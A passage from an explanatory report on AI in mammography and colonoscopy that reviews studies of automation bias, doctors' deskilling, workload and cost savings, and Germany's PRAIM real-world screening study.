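In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, though there was no AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

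| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that a wrong AI suggestion cut accuracy almost by half even among very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of practice on average. Experience helped most when the suggested rating was too high. In those cases, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for very experienced ones.

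These figures probably exaggerate the harm. The radiologists never rated a mammogram without a suggestion, so part of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions. A wrong rating also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the results directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. Its error rate of 12 in 40 was also high, but a lower rate would not necessarily make each error safer, because radiologists have more reason to trust an AI they have seen be right several hundred times in a row than one they have seen fail in three cases out of ten.

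Later studies of other kinds of image found that experience protects people from the AI's wrong marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for bulges in the arteries. When the AI wrongly marked a scan, the share of readings that called it unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

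A randomised trial in lung pathology suggests how much harm automation bias does when the AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its wrong answer in 12 of those 120, but their overall accuracy rose considerably. The result may not apply to screening, because pathologists study tissue from patients doctors already suspect are ill.

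### The study of 758 mammograms

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used a real AI product, the same one as in ScreenTrustCAD. They took 758 old mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, double-read the whole set without AI. Six weeks later they read it again with the AI's score and marks on the screen.

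| Share flagged or passed correctly, before discussion | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening readers, 2010 to 2013 | 64% | 96% |
| Study readers without AI | 84% | 67% |
| Study readers with AI | 78% | 85% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With the AI's help, the readers' sensitivity and specificity moved towards the AI's. The consensus discussion did not reverse the change. After the discussion, the readers recalled 23 fewer women with cancer and 71 fewer women without cancer.

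Between the two sessions, the readers withdrew 168 flags and added six. Of the withdrawn flags, 111 were on healthy women and 57 were on women with cancer. The readers seldom withdrew a flag on a finding they had rated as highly suspicious, and they were more likely to withdraw one on a faint distortion of the tissue than on specks of calcium. Recalls fell more for invasive cancers up to 15 mm (from 134 to 119) than for larger ones (from 134 to 128).

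These radiologists' unusual starting point makes it harder to conclude that AI made them miss cancers. In a set where half the women had cancer, they flagged a third of the healthy women, a rate no screening programme could tolerate. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and reading with the AI brought that rate part of the way back down. The original readers' sensitivity and specificity were already close to the AI's, so they would have had much less reason to change their decisions in response to the same software. Every reader also did the sessions in the same order, so their second look at the same mammograms may have differed from their first for reasons unrelated to AI.

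The study gives programmes a reason to choose the AI's threshold carefully even when the AI only advises. If the AI flags fewer cases than the readers do, the readers will probably start to flag fewer too. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift, which trades missed cancers against false alarms and might even be useful, from readers making more mistakes because the AI is wrong.

### Cancers without a mark

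A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), looked at the AI's mistakes separately. It tested ten readers from England's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and mammograms from 14 healthy women that it wrongly marked.

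On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women, and specificity in that group rose from 21% to 39%. If they had been following the AI's wrong marks too, they would have recalled more of these women.

One mammogram in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. The AI had placed three marks on a healthy woman's images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked a finding for recall without AI, but only two did with it. A reader already worried about a spot may well find a score of 35 reassuring. If so, the readers were following the AI in both groups of cases, and this happened to help in the healthy women.

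Experienced readers seem much more willing to drop a suspicion because of AI than to adopt one. The Stockholm readers withdrew 168 flags and added six, and in ScreenTrustCAD the consensus discussion dismissed most cases that only the AI had flagged. The effort of disagreeing may partly explain this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A radiologist who flags a mammogram the AI has passed has to mark the spot, and colleagues then have to discuss it, whereas agreeing that it is normal takes no further work.

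In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues from the eye-tracking results that readers missed cancers because their visual search contracted. The measured change seems too small to explain the misses. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, while their sensitivity fell by almost half. They may have looked at many of these cancers and judged them harmless because the AI hadn't marked them.

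Looking at less of the image does not always make people read it worse. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they looked longer at the tumours, and their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, but this difference just missed statistical significance.

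These results are compatible, because the cases in the British study were chosen to include many of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI marks 87% of the cancers in a programme, and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the other 13%. That lowers overall sensitivity by about 4 points. For the programme to find more cancers overall, the marks would have to raise sensitivity by more than about 5 points on the cancers the AI finds. Good software could plausibly achieve that, even with readers becoming much worse at finding the cancers it misses.

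None of this shows that people defer to software more than to each other. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, who gave people advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reader was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if the first reader was an AI rather than a person. Services in England that let the second reader see the first reader's decision already run some risk that a wrong decision will mislead the second reader, even without AI.

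### When cancer becomes rarer still

Triage and rule-out also change how often readers see a cancer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. Trained readers also missed a known cancer 30% of the time when researchers slipped the mammogram into routine clinical reading.

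Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, who led the laboratory work, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half the mammograms would only double the share with cancer among the rest, from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Triage of the kind used in MASAI changes the share much more. Screening found cancer in about one in 200 women in the trial's control group. If the AI gives its top score to a tenth of the examinations, and that tenth includes 87% of those cancers, about one in 23 high-scoring examinations has a cancer that people would find, compared with one in 1,400 of the others. A radiologist who read 3,000 low-scoring mammograms a year would see about two such cancers.

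Nobody knows whether reading gets noticeably worse when the cancer rate falls from one in 200 to one in 1,400, because cancer is very rare either way and the laboratory experiments did not test rates that low. The effect probably depends on how a programme arranges the work. Mixing low-scoring mammograms with others keeps the reader alert for cancers, which a separate list may not do. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a tab in the software used in Germany's PRAIM study that listed only the examinations tagged "normal", so that they could be read faster.

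Readers of the high-scoring mammograms may react the other way and become too suspicious. That would fit the rise in recalls in Córdoba.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

The evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had joined a trial in which they used an AI on some days and not on others. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after they had become familiar with it, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

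Other things changed at the same time, so this does not prove that AI erodes doctors' skills, though many people took it as proof. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

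On days with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% before the AI arrived, although chance could explain that difference. This doesn't show whether doctors lost skill. A loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would lower detection both with and without the AI, but so would a busier schedule or a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, which made little difference, but they could not adjust for workload. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

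A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
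| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. For experienced doctors, the data rule out a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate. But the two studies tested different conditions, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with it and days without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if real, may be temporary. A temporary effect would fit a habit of waiting for the AI's marks better than a loss of the ability to see adenomas.

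In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors get less practice at tasks the AI does reliably because they focus on other tasks, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

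A habit that appears only while readers alternate between working with and without AI would still matter for research. England's EDITH trial also switches AI on and off by the day. If readers became less careful on days without AI, double reading would perform worse than it did before the trial, and the AI would look better by comparison. The researchers could check for this by comparing each centre's double-reading results from before and during the trial.

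### What helps?

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before they open the AI's output. Kunar tested this with students who had learned to recognise a few tumours. Each student searched 1,000 mammograms, a tenth of which contained a tumour. They missed fewer tumours when the AI's marks appeared after their first decision than when the marks appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms. A separate group could choose whether to see the marks. They chose to see them only 34% of the time and missed 32% of tumours, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically.

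The American experience with CAD is a reason for caution. CAD's makers told radiologists to read the images before seeing the CAD marks, but Lehman and colleagues still found no benefit in practice. An eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, cited by Kunar, may help explain why. Readers who knew that CAD marks would follow looked at less of the image on their first search than readers who had no CAD.

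A stricter arrangement is to record the first decision and let it stand, as the German study of AI as a third reader did, so that the AI cannot persuade a reader to withdraw a flag. That rule would prevent the kind of loss that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw, though readers could still relax because they know a check is coming. A programme using triage could do the same by hiding the score from the first reader until after the decision.

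Hiding only the low scores is less promising. Readers soon learn that the software marks anything it rates as suspicious, so they learn much the same from an unmarked image as from a low score. In Kunar's first experiment, students missed more tumours on images with no mark than on images with a mark in the wrong place. Lowering the threshold so that fewer cancers go unmarked also has a drawback, because the British readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none.

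Warning people about the AI's mistakes has had mixed results. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a mild warning had no effect. A strong warning with explicit instructions reduced both missed tumours and false alarms when half the images contained a tumour. When only a tenth did, it reduced false alarms but not misses. Cancer is far rarer than that in screening, so training that relies on warnings may not reduce missed tumours, the mistakes that matter most.

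Another idea is to insert mammograms with known cancers into readers' daily work, so that they see cancer more often and learn when they have missed one. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people who were falsely told they had missed cancers missed fewer afterwards but raised more false alarms. Raising the share of cancers on a list of low-scoring mammograms to 10% would require inserting one known cancer for every nine mammograms already on the list. In a trial like MASAI, reading the inserted mammograms would use up about a ninth of the readings saved.

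Inserted cases look more useful for measuring automation bias than for reducing it. A programme could insert cancers that its AI had missed and count how many its readers catch with the AI on and with it off. About 50 readings with the AI on and 50 with it off would be enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 71% to 39%.

### Why did the trials go well?

In MASAI, AI-supported readers found more cancers than double readers, which may seem odd if automation bias is this strong. Trials do give good evidence against one fear, that radiologists often follow the AI's wrong marks. If they did, they would recall many more healthy women, but in MASAI the two groups recalled almost identical numbers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screens after radiologists began using AI.

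The trials provide much less evidence about cancers the AI leaves unmarked. In MASAI, about 34 of the cancers that double reading would find should have had low scores. Single readers working without bias would have caught about 30 of them, but only about 17 if they were as badly affected as the British readers. The 13 missed because of the bias would be hard to notice in a group where screening found 76 extra cancers. If half of them had appeared before the next screen, they would have added six or seven interval cancers, about half of what chance alone could add or remove.

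The only hint from ordinary practice that computer assistance makes people read worse is that American radiologists had lower sensitivity when they used CAD, but they may have used it on harder cases.

MASAI's own data could provide a better answer. The researchers could run the AI on the control group's mammograms and count the low-scoring cancers that radiologists found there without seeing a score. If the control group had about 34 such cancers and the AI group about 30, the radiologists were probably reading low-scoring mammograms as carefully as ever. A count closer to 17 in the AI group would mean they were reading them less carefully.

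## Does AI reduce the work, or move it?

Programmes are interested in triage, rule-out and second-reader AI mainly because they are short of people to read mammograms. The trials report how many readings AI saves, but a programme needs to know how many hours it saves and for which staff. Radiologists also spend time on consensus discussions and on examining recalled women, and AI can add to both.

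The table compares the main studies per 1,000 women screened, first without AI and then with it. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Study and AI's role | Readings | Discussions | Recalls | Biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, second reader | 2,000 → 1,000 | 74 → 89 | 29 → 28 | 6.9 → 7.3 |
| Warren and colleagues, second reader | 2,000 → 1,000 | 76 → 116 | 42 → 39 | – |
| MASAI, triage with marks | 2,070 → 1,155 | – | 19 → 21 | – |
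| AITIC, rule-out with AI support | 2,000 → 727 | – | 48 → 55 | – |
| ScreenTrustCAD, added reader | 2,000 → 2,000 | 74 → 108 | 29 → 31 | 6.9 → 7.4 |
| PRAIM, added reader | 2,000 → 2,000 | 111 → 113 | 38 → 37 | 9.6 → 10.4 |
| PRAIM, simulated rule-out | 2,000 → 870 | 111 → 90 | 38 → 33 | 9.6 → 10.1 |

Human readings fell by 44% in MASAI and 64% in AITIC. The 50% reduction in ScreenTrustCAD follows from the trial's design, since the AI did one of every two readings. Work at the later stages changed much less, and not always in the same direction.

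### From readings to hours

In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated how much radiologist time screening takes in Norway, where the screening database records the length of each reading. The median was 25 seconds and the mean 41 seconds, but they used one minute to avoid underestimating the work. They allowed five minutes for each consensus discussion between two or three radiologists, or 12.5 minutes of radiologist time, and an hour for each recalled woman, the same as 60 readings.

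In 2024 Norway's radiologists spent 6.5 person-years reading screening mammograms, 2.9 on discussions and 6.2 on recalled women. Replacing one reader with AI would save 3.3 person-years. That is half of the reading but only 4.5% of the work at the breast centres, whose radiologists also see women with symptoms. Reading takes up 5% of radiologists' time at one centre and 21% at another, so the share of work saved would vary a lot between centres.

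Dembrower and colleagues calculate that using AI as the second reader for 100,000 women would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. They note that the saving would still be considerable if a discussion took five times as long as a reading. In that case, the extra discussions would use up about 8% of it. On the Norwegian timings, which allow more time for each discussion, the readings saved come to 1,667 hours and the extra discussions take 325 hours. Slightly fewer recalls save another 131 hours. The net saving is about 1,470 hours, or 19% of the time that radiologists would otherwise spend on reading, discussions and recalls.

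For the three main trials, the results in minutes of radiologist time per 1,000 women are as follows.

| Trial | Reading time saved | Extra discussion time | Extra recall time | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,000 | 200 | −80 | 880 |
| MASAI | 910 | – | 90 | 820, before any change in discussions |
| AITIC | 1,270 | – | 420 | 850, before any change in discussions |

AITIC saved far more readings than the other two trials, but its extra recalls use up a third of the time this saved, so all three have about the same net time saving. The comparison is rough because it applies Norwegian timings to Sweden and Spain. AITIC's saving may be larger than the table shows, since almost half of its women had tomosynthesis, which takes longer to read.

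Extra recalls can easily cancel the whole saving. Replacing one reader saves 1,000 minutes per 1,000 women, which 17 extra recalls would use up. In the Dutch simulation by van Winkel and colleagues, which had no arbitration, the AI added about 21. In an example from Hovda and colleagues, a rise in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 person-years of work in Norway, more than the 3.3 saved.

### How long does an arbitration take?

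The estimates for second-reader AI depend heavily on how much work it takes to settle disagreements. Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing a reader "may simply shift effort to arbitration". That seems too pessimistic for Stockholm, where the extra discussions offset at most a fifth of the saving, but it is more accurate for some British services.

Warren and colleagues counted each arbitration as five readings and found that AI cut reading time by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. These percentages leave out the time the centres already spend on arbitration, which makes the starting workload look smaller and the saving larger. They also leave out the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the AI could not process, and which two people would still have to read. Including both reduces the saving to about 31% across the two centres. Kelly and colleagues included both in their simulation and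 found a saving of 32%, with 46% fewer readings and 60% more arbitration.

The saving also depends on how many people arbitrate. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the GEMINI researchers calculate that their main workflow would save 31% of readings if one person reviewed each disputed case, 25% if two did and 19% if three did.

Reviewers can dismiss many of the AI's false alarms quickly. In GEMINI, they settled 63% of the 1,345 extra cases within 30 seconds and about 90% within a minute, which is no longer than an ordinary reading. Multiplying the number of extra discussions by the average length of a discussion may therefore overestimate the time they take.

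The figure from ordinary use is between these estimates and the 50% in the headlines. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports that total reading time fell by 36% after Dembrower's team replaced the second radiologist with AI in routine screening. Patients' waiting time fell from five or six weeks to nothing, though comparing two periods cannot show how much of that drop the AI caused.

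An accurate figure for total workload can still hide a shift of work from one group of staff to another. Kelly and colleagues point out that some English services have radiographers read mammograms but leave arbitration to others. If AI replaces a radiographer's reading and sends more cases to radiologists for arbitration, the service saves time overall, but its radiologists, who are in shortest supply, have more to do.

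### The quick mammograms go first

Under rule-out, AI removes the mammograms that take the least time to read. Germany's PRAIM study measured this. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists using the AI spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations it had tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. The AI tagged 59.4% of their examinations as normal, so the average examination took

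0.594 × 39 + 0.406 × 67 ≈ 50 seconds

and the tagged ones accounted for 23 of those 50 seconds. Leaving them unread would remove 59% of the readings but only about 46% of the reading time. With the same timings, AITIC's 64% would be about 50%, and its net saving would fall below those of the two Swedish trials.

The radiologists could see the tag and may have worked faster because of it, so the 46% saving is on top of any time the tag had already saved. The researchers could not time the control group, so nobody knows how long the same examinations would have taken without the AI.

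The average remaining examination would take 67 seconds instead of 50. A service that cut its staff in proportion to the fall in readings and expected the remaining staff to read as many mammograms an hour as before would be asking them to work a third faster.

The published counts also show how different the remaining list would be.

| PRAIM, examinations read with AI support | All | Without those tagged "normal" |
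|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 260,739 | 105,848 |
| Share sent to a consensus discussion | 12% | 23% |
| Share of women recalled | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| Women with cancer found at screening | 1 in 155 | 1 in 64 |

The tagged examinations led to 8,032 discussions and 1,905 recalls, but to the detection of only 20 cancers. This is the best argument that rule-out can remove work instead of moving it, because without those readings the discussions and recalls would not have happened. Recalls fell by 15% in the simulation but rose in the live trial in Córdoba.

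A list with more cancers should help keep readers alert, but it is also more tiring if almost every image needs a close look. The GEMINI researchers acknowledge that their simulations assume a change in workload doesn't affect how well people read. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists took 149 seconds per case with AI and 146 without it, but those radiologists read a fixed set of cases that still included the easy ones, so the study doesn't show whether a harder list makes people slower or less accurate. To find out, researchers would need to compare the first and last hours of a reading session, with and without the easy mammograms.

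In the Warren study, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases were negative. An AI that flags more healthy women gives arbitrators more images with harmless findings that look suspicious.

Radiologists would also see fewer normal mammograms. At AITIC's rate, someone who now reads 3,000 a year would read about 1,100. The programme could keep each reader's number up by using about a third as many readers, but then it would have fewer people to call on if the AI failed. Trainees might be affected most, since they have to learn how much healthy breasts vary, and the normal mammograms left to read would mostly be odd-looking ones.

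### What the saved time is worth

Suppose a radiologist costs €150,000 a year to employ. The 3.3 person-years that Norway could save would then be worth about €490,000, or €2 for each woman screened. If the AI costs more than that per examination, the savings in reading time alone do not cover it. Hovda and colleagues list costs besides the licence, including hardware, connecting the software to existing systems, local testing and continuing quality checks. Much of this work falls to radiologists, physicists and IT staff, who are often in short supply.

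A British model gives more favourable results for AI, especially when it replaces human readers. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* simulates 100,000 women invited to screening from the age of 50, including their interval cancers and how long they live. In the simulation, replacing both readers with AI is the most cost-effective option, and replacing one reader is also cost-effective. Adding AI to two readers is not cost-effective, even though it gives women the largest health gain of the three.

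For the 163,016 women invited for the first time in 2024, the model estimates that AI-only reading would save £26.0 million a year, about 13% of what England's programme spends. The estimated total benefit, which also values each extra year of healthy life at £20,000, is £26.3 million. The difference is about £0.3 million, or 14 years of healthy life shared among all those women. Nearly all of the benefit is therefore money, and it depends on AI alone being about as accurate as the people it replaces. That has hardly been tested in breast screening, so the option that ranks first in the model has the weakest evidence. The researchers urge caution about the savings and say the gains in accuracy may shrink in routine use.

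### Will AI relieve the shortage?

The UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* said that success in the EDITH trial could free up "hundreds of radiologists and other specialists". This is hard to reconcile with the Norwegian timings. English services screen 2.15 million women a year. At a minute each, reading every woman's mammogram once takes about 36,000 hours, which is the work of 28 full-time people on Hovda's assumptions. Hundreds of readers, some of them radiographers, might each gain a little time, but the programme would not gain hundreds of posts.

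The United Kingdom is short of almost 2,000 radiologists, according to O'Hare in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. Even if all 28 posts belonged to radiologists, they would make little difference to that shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore has good reason to say that AI will not fix the immediate need for more radiologists.

The time AI saves on reading mammograms would still be a real help to a clinic with a waiting list. Deborah Cunningham, a consultant radiologist and one of the researchers behind the Kelly and Warren studies, says in O'Hare's article that it will let radiologists do more hands-on work such as needle biopsies. In Norway, reading every mammogram once takes about 4,100 hours a year. If seeing each recalled woman takes an hour, that is enough time to see another 4,100, compared with the 7,840 the programme now recalls.

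But the time would be spread across Norway's 95 screening radiologists, so each would gain about 43 hours a year, or less than an hour a week. A centre would have to combine those hours into whole clinic sessions, and each session also needs a room, an ultrasound machine and other staff.

Moving urgent X-rays up the queue may not speed up diagnosis if patients then have to wait for the rest of the service. In a British trial, AI moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue so that people with lung cancer could be diagnosed sooner. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* reports that, across 93,326 X-rays at five hospitals, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other, a difference well within chance. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting," said Nick Woznitza, who led the trial.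 Patients still had to wait for a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. The AI and the radiologists also disagreed on 30% of the X-rays, and experts carried out 28,000 reviews of those disagreements during the trial.

EDITH should provide better evidence for breast screening, because its ISRCTN entry lists cost-effectiveness among the planned comparisons. The comparison will be most useful to services if the researchers record hours separately for radiologists and radiographers and track the work through to the recall clinic. Managers could not tell from a reduction in readings alone whether women with lumps would be seen sooner.

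## What can ordinary use show that a trial cannot?

In a trial, the researchers decide when radiologists use the AI, and they often keep the same software throughout. In ordinary use, radiologists develop their own habits, the maker updates the software, and the mammograms come from whatever machines the clinics own. Studies of ordinary use can therefore reveal problems that a trial would have prevented. But it is harder to tell what caused their results, because nobody assigned the women to groups at random.

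### Radiologists who picked their own cases

The largest such study in breast screening is Germany's PRAIM, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites used X-ray machines from five makers, and 119 radiologists took part. The study excluded only women with cancelled examinations or missing results.

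Vara's AI scored every mammogram, but radiologists saw its output only if they opened Vara's viewing software. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" showed an alert and marked the suspicious spot, but only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal. The software gave no advice on the rest.

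Radiologists in PRAIM could choose between Vara's viewer and their old one for each examination. The researchers put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists had submitted a reading through Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists had used Vara's viewer, so PRAIM mostly compares one assisted and one unassisted reader with two unassisted readers.

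During the study, the researchers learned from feedback sessions that the AI's tag was influencing which viewer radiologists used. Some radiologists read all the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, then switched to the old one for the rest. They did this because Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts together, and marks made in one viewer did not display properly in the other during the consensus discussion.

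As a result, a larger share of the control group's mammograms were suspicious, so that group had more cancers to find. The published counts show how this distorted the comparison.

| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal" | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Not tagged "normal" | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| All | 6.4 | 6.0 |

The AI group's overall rate was only 8% higher. If both groups had matched the whole study's mix of tagged and untagged examinations, the rates would have been about 6.9 and 5.6, a difference of 23%.

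That correction is still too simple, because some radiologists used Vara's viewer much more than others, and radiologists also differ in how many women they recall. The researchers therefore used overlap weighting. They estimated each examination's probability of being in the AI group from its tag and the radiologists who read it. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by its estimated probability of being in the control group, and each control examination by its estimated probability of being in the AI group.

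Suppose one pair of radiologists used Vara's viewer for 90 of 100 tagged examinations. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so both sets have a total weight of 9. Pairs who always used the same viewer get almost no weight, because their results can't be compared across viewers.

| Per 1,000 women, after weighting | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
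|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more (5.7% to 30.8% more) |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 | 7.8% more (4.3% fewer to 21.3% more) |
| In situ cancers | 1.4 | 0.8 | 67.6% more (29.6% to 116.8% more) |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer (6.5% fewer to 1.7% more) |

The recall result depends heavily on the weighting. Before weighting, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4. Correcting for the tag alone would have widened that gap, so the adjustment for who read the mammograms must have closed it. Radiologists who recalled more women also seem to have used Vara's viewer more.

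The researchers tested their method with a placebo comparison, in which the AI could have had no effect. Detection differed by 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the range ran from 9.9% fewer to 11.6% more, so some bias is still possible. The weighting also treats all untagged examinations alike. Before weighting, 3.7% of those in the AI group scored high enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group, so the two sets differed slightly.

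More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer high-grade invasive cancers, 0.6 per 1,000 women compared with 0.8. That difference is a poor sign if real, but it only just reached statistical significance and was one of many comparisons. PRAIM's published results do not include interval cancers, which would help show whether the extra detection benefited women.

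### Two roles in the same women

PRAIM tested AI as an added reader, but its records also show what people contribute by reading the examinations that AI rule-out would remove from human reading. Both columns below describe the AI group.

| | Safety-net alerts shown to a radiologist | Examinations tagged "normal" and read by people |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,233 | 154,891 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
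| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer found | 2.7 | 95 |

Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts. The paper's claim that the 204 cancers found this way would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read every mammogram and may have flagged some of them anyway. If the second radiologist had flagged none, the alerts would account for about 0.8 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Of the 204 cancers, 30% were in situ, compared with 17% of cancers in the control group.

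Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Later diagnoses should show how many of those women had cancer, and so whether the radiologists were too dismissive.

Reading the tagged examinations took far more work and found far fewer cancers. At the measured mean of 39 seconds per reading, reading each one twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found.

The researchers then simulated rule-out by treating every tagged examination as normal, whatever the radiologists had decided. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. The higher detection was not a benefit of rule-out, because most of the extra cancers were found through the safety net, which the simulated strategy kept. In the AITIC trial, most of the extra cancers were similarly found through AI support for the remaining examinations.

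The control group gives a better idea of what rule-out would do by itself. In that group, 25 of the 1,202 cancers were in tagged examinations, so a programme that stopped reading these and changed nothing else would miss about 2% of the cancers it now finds. PRAIM therefore supports using rule-out together with the safety net, which more than makes up for the loss.

### Did the "normal" tag make people miss cancers?

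Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers in the AI group's tagged examinations instead of 20. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

Automation bias is an obvious possible explanation. A radiologist who sees "normal" beside an examination may search it less carefully, and the median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations, compared with 30 for those without a tag or an alert. But the way radiologists chose their viewer could also explain the gap in detection. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination had good reason to reopen it in the old viewer, which had better tools for difficult cases. If the other radiologist had also used the old viewer, any cancer they found then counted towards the control group.

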